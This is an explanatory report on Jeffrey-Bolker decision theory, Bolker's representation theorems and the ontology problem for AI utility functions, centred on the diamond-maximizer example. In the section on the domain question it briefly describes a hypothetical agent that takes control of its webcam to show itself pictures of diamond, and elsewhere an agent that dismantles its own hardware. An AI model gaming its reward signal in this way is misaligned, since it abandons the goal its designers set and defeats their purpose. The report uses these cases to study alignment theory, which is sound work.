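# Jeffrey-Bolker decision theory and the ontology problem for utility functions

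## What is the ontology problem for utility functions?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. On the standard account, each possible outcome has a utility, a number that measures how good the agent considers that outcome. The agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities given the action. Jeffrey-Bolker decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, keeps the averaging but changes what utilities are assigned to. Some researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) are interested in it because of the ontology problem. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world.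 The ontology problem is how to say what the agent's values are about when its ontology is incomplete, mistaken or changing.

Suppose a gardener has to decide in the evening whether to cover her seedlings, and she gives frost a probability of 0.3. If she covers them, the result is worth 8 to her with frost and 9 without (the cover is a nuisance and blocks some light). If she leaves them bare, it is worth 0 with frost and 10 without. Covering has an expected utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.7, and leaving them bare has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should cover them.

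Formally, utilities like the gardener's four numbers are usually assigned to worlds. A world is a complete description of how things might be, one that settles every proposition. A proposition (many authors say "event") is anything that may be true or false and that the agent can consider. "Frost comes and the seedlings have a cover" is a proposition but not a world, since it leaves open the price of tomatoes in August and the position of every molecule in the greenhouse. A utility function over worlds gives each world a number. If utility is defined this way, the gardener's 8 is shorthand for an average over all the worlds in which she covers the seedlings and frost comes. She has never worked out that average and never could, but this hardly matters for a decision about seedlings.

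The ontology problem matters more for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. People are embedded agents, and so is any AI system that runs on a physical computer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of good reasoning for such agents. Two of these obstacles are that an agent's models must fit inside the environment they model, and that the agent must reason about itself as one more physical system. Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, argued in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) that a theory of intelligent learning should not presuppose that present-day physics is correct, since the world looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries. An agent that learns better physics than its programmers knew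 will have a new set of possible worlds, and a utility function written for the old set may not assign a value to any of the new ones.

### The diamond maximizer

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this problem an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a certain region of space at a certain temperature, which is easy to define in terms of moving atoms. The agent then replaces its classical model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all.

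The version with diamond came a few years later from MIRI. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, imagined rating a system by how much diamond its environment contains after it has acted, where "diamond" means a particular arrangement of atoms. The goal is about atoms, but the system's model of its environment is a computer program together with a record of inputs and outputs. They called the problem of finding the atoms in the program ontology identification. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, turned the example into the open problem of describing a program, with unlimited computing power, that would fill the universe with about as much diamond as physics allows. He chose diamond because it has a crisp definition, as carbon atoms that each bond to exactly four other carbon atoms. A failure to specify such an agent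 therefore can't be blamed on the complexity of the goal, as it might be if the goal were human welfare.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) illustrates the problem with a system trained to produce diamond. Its programmers have an atomic model of physics. They label each training example with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others, and they hard-code a tool that identifies atoms in the system's model of the world. Later the system develops nuclear physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool may find no atoms. If so, every outcome the system considers at all likely gets the same score, and its behaviour depends on the tiny remaining probability that atoms are basic after all.

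Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.999 to nuclear physics and 0.001 to a contrived theory in which atoms are basic. Plan A would yield a million tonnes of ordinary diamond if nuclear physics is true and nothing otherwise. Plan B would yield one gram if the contrived theory is true and nothing otherwise. Because the tool detects no carbon in any nuclear outcome, plan A scores 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0 = 0, while plan B scores 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The system therefore chooses plan B, which is the correct choice under its utility function.

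Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that Yudkowsky helped to found, tells a stranger version. Its agent can only entertain universes made of classical atoms. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the simplest hypothesis still open to the agent is that a gigantic computer, itself built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation. This looks like an error of belief, where the agent in Soares's story suffers from a gap in its values, but the article treats the two as equivalent in behaviour. An agent that gives zero probability to universes made of quarks acts just like one that gives all such universes the same utility. (That holds as long as the agent's actions don't change how likely such universes are; the constant then adds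 the same amount to every option and drops out of the comparison.)

A chemist who learned nuclear physics would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, plus electrons, and would go on counting them. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it, which is slightly too pessimistic, since de Blanc had already offered an ad hoc method for very small models. The step also involves a judgment about what to value. Once an agent knows about neutrons, it can see that carbon-14 has two more of them than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds, so it has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky's definition of the goal allows a carbon nucleus any number of neutrons, so for him it does, but only a programmer who knows about neutrons can write that clause. An agent whose instructions predate the discovery has to make the judgment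 some other way. The Arbital article compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees once we have learned that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have only some of them.

The problem can arise without a revolution in physics and, according to the Arbital article, will probably arise long before one. The programmers may know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the agent's model, because the agent built that model itself in a format nobody chose. A realistic agent would also think at several levels, about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry, and would change how it represents diamond whenever it found a more efficient way.

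### Reductive utility

Behind the diamond agent stands a general picture of what it is to have preferences. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, gave the picture a name, reductive utility, in order to argue against it. Abram Demski, who was working on embedded agency at MIRI, published the essay in April of that year on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place. He defined the view by three tenets:

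1. The worlds over which a rational agent spreads its beliefs are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
2. A utility function from worlds to real numbers represents the agent's preferences.
3. That function is computable.

Demski tried to make each tenet attractive before he attacked it. For physical worlds, he gave the ordinary reductionist argument that the world is made of some basic stuff, such as quarks or strings, and that everything there is to know about the world is a set of statements about that stuff. These statements are logically independent of one another and together determine everything. He relaxed this view slightly to let an agent also have beliefs about where it is in the universe, which no description of the universe as a whole supplies.

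Making utility a function of worlds is appealing because it lets an agent have preferences about things it never observes, which a standard reinforcement learner, maximizing a reward signal, does not have. But it also implies that the physical facts settle every question of value, so there are no further moral facts for the agent to be uncertain about. It also demands a lot of the utility function. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty and consciousness, the function has to contain detectors that can identify each of them from descriptions of quarks. The tool that looked for carbon atoms in Soares's story was a simple detector of this kind, and it failed the first time the physics changed.

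A world *w* can be represented as an infinite string of true-or-false answers to all the basic physical questions. The utility function *U* is computable if there is a program that takes *w* and any margin of error ε greater than zero, outputs a rational number within ε of *U*(*w*), and halts. Demski gave three reasons for requiring computability: an agent must be able to use its utility function in its own calculations, a utility function located in a brain must run on that brain, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences. He openly considered these reasons weak. The requirement also excludes some preferences that are simple to state, because a program that halts has read only finitely many of the answers.

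It is unclear how many people hold this view in full. Demski conceded in the essay that he might be attacking a straw man, since he could not recall anyone setting out and defending the view except in conversation. In a later comment he said that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration and really had three separate points. First, an agent's beliefs can attach directly to propositions, without needing underlying worlds. Second, utility can do the same, with similar advantages. Third, an uncomputable utility function looks very odd if utility is a function on worlds, but less odd if the agent only ever works with expectations about propositions and the function on worlds is something a theorist might reconstruct afterwards.

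This admission means that one can accept part of reductive utility and reject the rest. One could keep worlds and utility functions but give up computability. One could also keep a computable utility function, define it over descriptions of people and diamonds, and leave the physics to the agent's beliefs. An argument against utility as a function of quarks does not apply to the second position. Demski granted this in another comment, and said that his essay argued only for a plausibly more useful alternative to one specific view that includes utility functions.

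### Three questions in one problem

The phrase "ontology problem" covers several distinct things that a theory of values might have to explain. It helps to split them into three, using a division and labels that are new to this report.

- **The domain question:** what does the agent assign utility to?
- **The transfer question:** how do values stated in old concepts apply once the concepts change?
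- **The self-description question:** how can an agent represent itself, its acts and its limited reasoning within the world it values?

Suppose the diamond agent answers the domain question by assigning utility to propositions, such as "there are a thousand tonnes of diamond on Earth". It no longer needs a utility for every complete configuration of the universe. But when it learns nuclear physics, it still has to work out how that proposition bears on nuclei with six protons and eight neutrons, and the utility it gave the old proposition doesn't help. Answering the transfer question doesn't settle the domain question either. De Blanc's method is an attempt to answer the transfer question by mapping the states of the new model back onto the states of the old one, so utility belongs to states both before and after. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would leave open whether states are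 the right things to value.

The transfer question does not arise if the utility function's domain is the agent's own inputs. AIXI, an idealized agent devised by Marcus Hutter, values only its inputs, and the set of possible inputs stays the same however much physics changes. De Blanc considered this solution and rejected it because designers care about what happens in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. For example, an agent that values the sight of diamond can take control of its webcam and show itself pictures, so this choice of domain avoids the translation problem but gives up the goal the designers wanted to translate.

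Arbital also considers another possible solution, in which an agent that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal asks its programmers. To do that, the agent must find them in its new model of the world. If its instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it must reinterpret that description too, which is the same problem it had with its goal.

The self-description question is also separate from the other two. Yudkowsky proposed a simplified "unreflective" diamond maximizer, which runs on a computer of unlimited power outside the physical universe. This agent never has to think about its own hardware, yet nobody knows how to specify it, and he thought it plausible that ontology identification was the main difficulty left. Conversely, an agent on an ordinary physical machine could have the true and final physics and a correct definition of diamond, so that nothing needs translating,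 and still fail to represent itself. Suppose, as in an argument Soares makes about idealized predictors, that it considers only environments that need at most *t* steps of computation per turn. Running through them all takes the agent more than *t* steps per turn, and any environment that contains the agent needs at least as many steps as the agent does. The agent therefore gives probability zero to every environment in which it exists, so it could take apart its own circuit boards for the carbon without seeing any danger.

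Demski's alternative to reductive utility addresses the domain question. He proposed that an agent should assign utility directly to the propositions it can consider, whether they concern diamonds or quarks, and need not derive those utilities from a function over worlds. Jeffrey and Bolker supplied axioms for preferences of this kind. How far the proposal also helps with transfer and self-description is disputed.

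## What do the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms say, and what do they prove?

Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965; second edition 1983), and Bolker supplied the mathematics. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker recalled that he had hoped to prove theorems about the algebras that occur in quantum mechanics, but never came close to doing so. The theorem he proved instead, in his 1965 dissertation, turned out to fit Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey acknowledged in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that the theorem predated his book and made it possible. Bolker published the proof in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and explained it to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

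### The desirability rule

An agent in Jeffrey's theory has two numbers for each proposition A that it can consider: a probability P(A) and a desirability U(A), which is how good the agent expects things to be if A is true. Acts are propositions like any others, so "the gardener covers her seedlings" belongs to the same collection as "frost comes". One rule ties the numbers together. If A and B cannot both be true, then

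U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In words, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each proposition is.

Take the gardener again, and suppose she thinks she is as likely to cover the seedlings as not, whatever the weather. Her probabilities and desirabilities are then:

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Covers them | P = 0.15, U = 8 | P = 0.35, U = 9 |
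| Leaves them bare | P = 0.15, U = 0 | P = 0.35, U = 10 |

The desirability of covering the seedlings is (0.15 × 8 + 0.35 × 9) / 0.5 = 8.7, and the desirability of leaving them bare is (0.15 × 0 + 0.35 × 10) / 0.5 = 7. These equal the expected utilities she had before, because her probability of covering cancels out. The rule also assigns desirabilities to things she can't control. The desirability of frost is (0.15 × 8 + 0.15 × 0) / 0.3 = 4, and that of no frost is 9.5. These last two depend on what she expects to do. If she were 90 per cent sure of covering the seedlings, the desirability of frost would rise to (0.27 × 8 + 0.03 × 0) / 0.3 = 7.2, even though the four desirabilities in the table would stay the same.

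The tautology T, the proposition that is true whatever happens, also has a desirability. She can compute it by dividing the possibilities according to her acts, 0.5 × 8.7 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.85, or according to the weather, 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9.5 = 7.85. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this agreement between different divisions partition invariance and thinks that any reasonable theory of choice must have it. Without it, an agent could trust its calculation only after dividing the possibilities so finely that nothing it cares about remains open, which people facing real decisions never do.

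The mathematics is simpler if we define a third quantity, v(A) = U(A)P(A). Multiplying out the desirability rule gives v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B) for incompatible A and B, so v is additive, as probability is. Unlike probability, v can be negative, which makes it a signed measure. For the gardener, v is 4.35 for covering the seedlings, 3.5 for leaving them bare and 7.85 for the tautology. Desirability is one additive quantity divided by another, U(A) = v(A)/P(A), which is why Bolker's work on quotients of measures was relevant.

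### Conditions on the propositions

Bolker's theorem starts with a ranking of propositions by preference, with no numbers in it. The theorem lists conditions that guarantee that some probability function P and utility function U produce the ranking. Some of the conditions concern the collection of propositions, which must be a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. The ranking leaves out the contradiction.

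A Boolean algebra is closed under "not", "and" and "or". Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, motivates this by treating the algebra as the agent's stock of concepts. An agent that can consider frost and can consider hail can also consider frost without hail. The ranking excludes the contradiction because its v-value and probability are both 0, so their ratio, 0/0, is undefined.

An algebra is atomless if every proposition in it, other than the contradiction, divides into more specific ones. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with a refreshing swim with friends, which Leonard Savage, the founder of the best-known rival theory, had used as a typical final outcome. The swimmer may or may not get cramp, and if she does, she may or may not drown. How much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp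 and drowning are, and how much she wants the swim with cramp depends on how likely she thinks she would be to drown. In an atomless algebra every outcome can be divided further in this way, so every desirability is an average of further desirabilities, and no layer of outcomes has a value independent of belief (though a theorist may still be able to recover a utility function over worlds, as Herrmann points out). Atomlessness also ensures that there are propositions of every intermediate probability to compare.

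Completeness means that any set of propositions, even an infinite one, has a disjunction and a conjunction in the algebra. Bolker needs these disjunctions and conjunctions to state his continuity condition.

A pointer that can stop anywhere on a dial gives an example of such an algebra. The propositions are the regions where it might stop, and two regions count as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of zero length. We can divide any region of nonzero length in two, and then divide each part again. This never produces a single point, because a point has zero length and so counts as the contradiction.

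No person has preferences over anything so rich. Joyce (1999), in the chapter *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, admits that an agent could have a probability and a desirability without meeting the structural requirements of completeness and atomlessness. He defends them as requirements of extendibility, meaning that a rational agent need not have all these preferences but should be able to add the missing ones without becoming incoherent.

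### Conditions on preference

For any two propositions, the agent must either prefer one or be indifferent between them, and these comparisons must be transitive. This is a strong requirement, but a single scale of real numbers can't represent a ranking that doesn't meet it.

Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference at the limit of an infinite sequence of propositions. Let A₁ be "the drought ends within a day", A₂ "the drought ends within two days", and so on. Their disjunction is "the drought ends some day". If the agent ranks this disjunction strictly between propositions B and C, it must also rank every Aₙ strictly between B and C from some point in the sequence onwards. A matching requirement holds for sequences of increasingly specific propositions and their conjunction.

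The averaging axiom concerns incompatible propositions. If the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must lie strictly between them, and if it is indifferent between A and B, it must be indifferent between each of them and "A or B". For example, the gardener's 7.85 for "frost or no frost" lies between 4 and 9.5. Broome stresses that this axiom is modest compared with the independence axiom of other expected utility theories, which critics often attack. Independence concerns mixtures of prospects in any proportions. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions combine according to the probabilities they already have, so the agent never has to judge a mixture in which someone has set the chance of frost at 0.99.

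The averaging axiom implies that no proposition in the ranking can have probability 0. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, and B has probability 0. Then B has no weight in the average, so "A or B" is exactly as desirable as A, which violates the axiom. Bolker's defence, as Broome reports it, was that an agent can leave such propositions out of its algebra. This is reasonable for one agent at one time, but it causes trouble when the agent becomes certain of something.

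Impartiality is the least intuitive of the axioms. Suppose A and B are incompatible and the agent is indifferent between them. Suppose also that a third proposition C is incompatible with both, and that the agent ranks it either above or below them. If the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then it must also be indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D that is incompatible with both A and B.

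The axiom is needed because comparing "A or C" with "B or C" tests whether two equally desirable propositions, A and B, are equally probable. Let A and B both have desirability 4, and let C have desirability 10 and probability 0.2. If A has probability 0.1, then "A or C" has desirability (0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.3 = 8. If B has probability 0.3, then "B or C" has desirability (0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.5 = 6.4, which is lower because B is more probable than A and so gets more weight in the average. The two disjunctions are equally desirable only if A and B have the same probability. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition the agent uses.

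### The existence theorem

Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences on a complete atomless algebra meet these four conditions, then there is a probability measure P and a signed measure v such that, for all propositions A and B other than the contradiction,

the agent prefers A to B or is indifferent if and only if v(A)/P(A) ≥ v(B)/P(B).

If we define U(A) as v(A)/P(A), the desirability rule follows directly, because both v and P add up over incompatible propositions. An agent whose ranking satisfies the axioms therefore ranks propositions as if it assigned each one a probability and averaged desirabilities by the rule, even if it has no concept of numbers.

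Bolker's later account of the proof turns on a function of a number x and a proposition A:

J(x, A) = x·P(A) − v(A).

Since v(A) = U(A)P(A), J equals P(A)(x − U(A)), which is how far A's desirability falls short of x, weighted by A's probability. J is zero exactly when x is the desirability of A. For covering the seedlings, J is 0.5x − 4.35, which is zero at x = 8.7. For a fixed x, the J of a disjunction of incompatible propositions is the sum of their individual J values. J also rises steadily with x for any given A and crosses zero once.

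The proof runs in the opposite direction, constructing J before P or v. From averaging and continuity alone, Bolker derived a function that is additive in A and increasing in x, and whose zeros reproduce the agent's ranking. But this function need not have the form x·P(A) − v(A), so the ranking need not come from a probability and a desirability.

An agent's ranking can obey averaging throughout and still give conflicting results on the test of equal probability. Suppose an agent counts every shortfall twice. She rates a proposition at the level x where its surpluses above x equal twice its shortfalls below x, with both weighted by probability. Let A have probability 0.10 and be worth 4 however it comes true. Let B have probability 0.14, of which 0.08 is worth 10 and 0.06 is worth 0. She rates B at 4 as well, since 0.08 × 6 = 2 × 0.06 × 4. With a C of probability 0.1 that is worth 10, she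 rates both "A or C" and "B or C" at 6, so A and B seem equally probable. With a D of probability 0.1 that is worth 0, she rates "A or D" at about 1.33 and "B or D" at 2, so A and B seem to have different probabilities.

Impartiality excludes the invented agent. To prove that it excludes everyone like her, Bolker treated signed measures as vectors, which one can add together and multiply by numbers. Each level x gives one vector, the measure J(x, ·). If J has the form x·P − v, all these vectors lie in the plane that P and v span. Bolker showed that an agent's preferences are impartial if and only if the vectors lie in a plane, which the invented agent's do not. When they do, one can choose two measures in the plane as coordinates, with one serving as P and the other as v.

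In notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour (*The Logic of Decision*, 1998), Bolker compared impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". He asked how much decision theory could survive on weaker assumptions, and what a ranking whose measures span three dimensions would mean.

### What happens when the agent learns something

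Suppose the agent learns for certain that E is true and updates by conditioning, the standard Bayesian method. Its new probability for A is P(A and E)/P(E). If its values haven't changed, v changes in the same way, to v(A and E)/P(E). Dividing the new v by the new probability gives the new desirability of A, which is U(A and E).

If the gardener learns that frost is coming, the desirability of covering the seedlings falls from 8.7 to 8, and that of leaving them bare falls from 7 to 0. If she learns that there will be no frost, covering them rises to 9 and leaving them bare rises to 10, so she should leave them bare. What she learns can change her preference between the two acts, but it doesn't change the four desirabilities she started from.

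Evidence is often less clear-cut. She may raise her probability of frost from 0.3 to 0.6 after glancing at the evening sky, without learning anything she could put into a sentence. Jeffrey also had a rule for this, which he called probability kinematics. She changes the probabilities of frost and no frost to their new values and leaves all probabilities conditional on either one unchanged. Covering the seedlings then has desirability 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4, and leaving them bare has desirability 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) aimed to model changes of preference by combining this rule with Jeffrey's decision theory.

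Jeffrey proposed setting the desirability of the tautology at 0, so that good news is positive and bad news negative. For the gardener this means subtracting 7.85 from everything, which puts frost at −3.85 and no frost at 1.65. Now she learns that frost is coming. By the updating formula, frost still has desirability −3.85, but because it is now certain, Jeffrey's convention puts it at 0. Orri Stefánsson rejected the assumption that a proposition keeps its desirability when the agent learns it, arguing that it is inconsistent with Jeffrey's account. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz replies that one can keep the agent's basic values fixed or keep the tautology at 0, but not both, and that the choice is only one of scale, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit. On the old scale, covering the seedlings is now at 0.15 and leaving them bare at −7.85. On a new scale with frost at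 0, they are at 4 and −4. The gap is 8 on both scales, so the decision is the same. Schwarz adds that Jeffrey (1977), in *A note on the kinematics of preference*, had already made most of these points.

Jeffrey's note also dealt with a harder problem, that of an agent who is certain of its own act. Once the gardener has irrevocably decided to cover the seedlings, covering has probability 1 and the same desirability as the tautology, so her decision seems to have turned her preference into indifference. Jeffrey replied that one should compare desirabilities from before and after the decision. The tautology's desirability was 7.85 when she was undecided and is 8.7 now, so she can see that she is better off for having decided.

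Joyce accepts this reply but finds it incomplete. Suppose the gardener could also have carried the pots indoors. While spreading the cover, she should be able to think that carrying them indoors would have been better than leaving the seedlings bare. But she now gives both of those acts probability 0, so Jeffrey's formula can't assign them separate desirabilities. Joyce therefore replaces ordinary conditional probabilities with Rényi-Popper measures, which can have definite values even when the condition has probability 0. This goes beyond Bolker's theorem, which covers only propositions of positive probability.

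These rules only redistribute probability among propositions already in the agent's algebra, so they do not describe what happens when the diamond maximizer first conceives of a neutron.

### One set of preferences, many probabilities

In most expected utility theories the agent's preferences determine its probabilities completely, and its utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. Bolker's second theorem implies that in Jeffrey's theory they usually do neither. If P and v represent an agent's preferences, then P' and v' represent the same preferences if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

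v' = av + bP and P' = cv + dP,

with three side conditions. The first, ad − bc > 0, keeps the ranking from turning upside down. The second, c·v(T) + d = 1, makes the new probability of the tautology equal to 1. The third, c·v(A) + d·P(A) > 0 for every A in the ranking, keeps the new probabilities positive. The new desirabilities are U' = (aU + b)/(cU + d). When c is 0 this is just a change of zero and unit, but when c is not 0 the probabilities change as well.

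An example with three cases illustrates this. Let A be an ordinary season in the garden, B a bumper crop and C a blight, and let desirability be constant within each, so that dividing them further makes no difference. One description of the gardener gives A, B and C probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and desirabilities 0, 1 and −1, so v is 0, 0.25 and −0.25. The values a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 meet all three side conditions. With these values, v' is the same as v, and the new probabilities are 0.5v + P.

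| Proposition | P | U | P' | U' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 2/3 |
| A or B | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 2/7 |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A or B or C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −2/5 |
| C | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Both descriptions rank the propositions in the same order. In the first, the gardener thinks a bumper crop and a blight are equally likely, and she would dislike the blight as much as she would enjoy the crop. In the second, she thinks the crop is three times as likely as the blight, and she would dislike the blight three times as much as she would enjoy the crop. None of her preferences between propositions in the algebra can show which description is right.

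In this example, any c between −1 and 1 meets the side conditions (with d = 1), and the probability of blight is 0.25 × (1 − c). Her preferences are therefore compatible with any probability of blight strictly between 0 and 0.5. But they fix the probability of an ordinary season at 0.5, because an ordinary season is exactly as desirable as the tautology.

The same preferences can fit more than one probability function because the test behind impartiality compares the probabilities of two propositions only if the agent likes them equally. If P and P' both fit the agent's preferences, then P'(A) = P(A)(cU(A) + d), where U is the utility function paired with P, and c and d are constants. Switching from P to P' therefore multiplies the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same factor, which preserves their ratio, but it can change the ratio between propositions that differ in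 desirability.

Demski, in *Probability is real and value is complex*, draws each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal part is P, whose vertical part is v, and whose slope is the proposition's desirability. If A and B are incompatible, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". Switching between equivalent descriptions of an agent's preferences then means changing the axes, for instance by rotating them. Demski credits the picture to Scott Garrabrant, who built on a 2009 observation by Vladimir Nesov. In Demski's example, a traveller must go left or right without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. Suppose she gives each of the four combinations of path and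 world a probability of 0.25, so that her path is no evidence about which world she is in. If we rotate the axes by 30 degrees and rescale so that probabilities again add up to 1, her preferences stay the same, but going left now makes it about 75 per cent likely that she is in Right World. So an agent's preferences may not even determine whether it regards two things as independent.

Demski agreed with readers who found this peculiar. One of them suspected that the result depended on a label, because if we start with only a ranking and split a utility into a ratio, we have no particular reason to call the denominator a probability. That seems right if we have only the ranking, and the known remedies for non-uniqueness all add something to the ranking.

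One remedy is to suppose that the agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower bound. The new probabilities stay positive only if cU(A) + d is positive for every A, and if U takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, c must be 0. As the desirabilities extend further in both directions, the range of possible values for c narrows around 0. If the gardener has two more prospects, worth 1000 and −1000, each with the same tiny probability, then c must lie between −0.001 and 0.001, which fixes the probability of blight to within 0.1% of its value.

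Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can have unbounded desirabilities. Other theories exclude unbounded utility because of the St. Petersburg paradox, in which someone builds a gamble of infinite value by attaching chosen probabilities to ever better prizes. Broome observes that nobody can build such a gamble in Jeffrey's theory, because nobody gets to choose the probabilities, so the theory doesn't need to exclude unbounded desirability. But he complains that nobody has explained in intuitive terms what is special about the preferences of an agent with unbounded desirabilities. Such an agent can always find something better and something worse, but so can some agents with bounded desirabilities. Joyce thinks that rational agents should never have unbounded preferences, and concludes that non-uniqueness is the normal case in Jeffrey's theory.

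Joyce's own remedy is to give the agent a confidence ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the agent considers them, in addition to its preference ranking. Bruno de Finetti's axioms for such a ranking require that the agent can compare any two propositions, that its comparisons are transitive, and that it ranks the tautology as more likely than the contradiction. They also require that X is ranked at least as likely as Y exactly when "X or Z" is ranked at least as likely as "Y or Z", for any Z incompatible with both. The mathematician C. Villegas proved in 1964 that if the ranking also meets a continuity condition and an atomlessness condition, exactly one probability function fits it. Joyce also requires the two rankings to cohere, meaning that if every probability function compatible with the agent's preferences makes X more likely than Y, the agent must be more confident of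 X. He proves in his 1999 book that the two rankings together determine a unique probability function, and a desirability function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

According to Herrmann, Arif Ahmed obtained a similar result in 2014 by adding only judgements that the agent is equally confident of two propositions. One such judgement is enough in the garden example. If the gardener considers blight and a bumper crop equally likely, then 0.25 × (1 − c) = 0.25 × (1 + c), so c = 0 and the first description is correct.

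This remedy has a philosophical drawback, which Joyce readily accepts. Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage hoped to derive the laws of rational belief from the laws of rational preference, but this can't be done in Jeffrey's theory. An agent with bounded preferences can satisfy every one of Bolker's axioms and still be more confident of X than of Y while also being more confident of not-X than of not-Y, which no probability function allows. This can happen whenever the agent's preferences don't settle which of X and Y is likelier. One could insist that a rational agent has no beliefs beyond those its preferences require. Joyce answers with the example of a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire and can still think some events unlikely. The example is persuasive, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to work out both what an agent believes and what it values from its preferences between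 propositions alone.

### Do the axioms presuppose what they derive?

Broome noticed a weakness in using the existence theorem to argue that a rational agent ought to average desirabilities by probability. Anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept that conclusion, but the case for one of them, impartiality, already assumes it. The case is that comparing "A or C" with "B or C" tests whether A and B are equally probable, which is true only because the desirability of a disjunction is a probability-weighted average. Broome found this unsatisfactory, though no more so than a corresponding postulate of Savage's. Herrmann calls it "kind of cheating" and notes that Jeffrey had made the same point in his book.

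The proof is not circular, because the impartiality axiom mentions only preferences, but it need not persuade someone who rejects that axiom. Someone who counts shortfalls twice will violate impartiality, and her tests of equal probability will give conflicting results. She can reply that, given how she rates things, they were never tests of equal probability. Bolker's theorem is better understood as characterizing exactly those rankings of a complete atomless algebra that a positive probability and a desirability can generate.

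Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, objects to starting from preferences. On the usual interpretation, an agent's probabilities and utilities are only a convenient summary of what it prefers. "Maximize expected utility" then gives no guidance, because an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms already does this, and if its preferences violate them, the probabilities and utilities in the calculation aren't its own. A theorem of this kind also doesn't show that the probability it constructs is the agent's actual degree of belief. Easwaran also doubts that norms of belief, which many philosophers connect with the aim of truth, could arise from the role of belief in action. He instead takes probability and utility as given and derives preferences from them. He starts with a very restricted dominance principle and adds rules about when an agent should be indifferent,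 checking at each step that no new requirement contradicts an old one. With some natural assumptions, this yields all the preferences of standard expected utility theory, and some that the standard theory leaves open.

Easwaran's theory concerns acts with uncertain outcomes, so it is not a version of Jeffrey's, but one can take the same approach with propositions. One starts with a positive probability on the algebra and a desirability that obeys the desirability rule, and the agent prefers whichever proposition has the higher desirability. Averaging is then a theorem, because a weighted average of two different numbers lies between them. Impartiality is also a theorem, by the arithmetic of the test. The given probability is the agent's, although others would still fit the same preferences. The weighted averaging in the desirability rule now needs a separate defence, whereas Bolker's axioms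 at least broke it into parts that one can examine separately.

This approach also assumes much less about the algebra. The gardener's table has four cells, which generate sixteen propositions. It satisfies the desirability rule, but Bolker's theorem does not apply to it because its cells are atoms. The rule works whether the smallest propositions are coarse cells like hers or complete worlds, and even if there are no smallest propositions.

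## Does the theory really do without worlds?

In Jeffrey's theory, as Demski presents it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, propositions are the basic objects. An agent can combine them with "and", "or" and "not", but the theory doesn't assume that these operations are intersections, unions and complements of sets of worlds. "We need not assume there are 'worlds' at all," Demski wrote.

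Such a theory could still contain worlds if its algebra had maximally specific propositions, each of which settles every other proposition. An atomless algebra has none, so however much detail the gardener puts into a description of next August, the description leaves something open.

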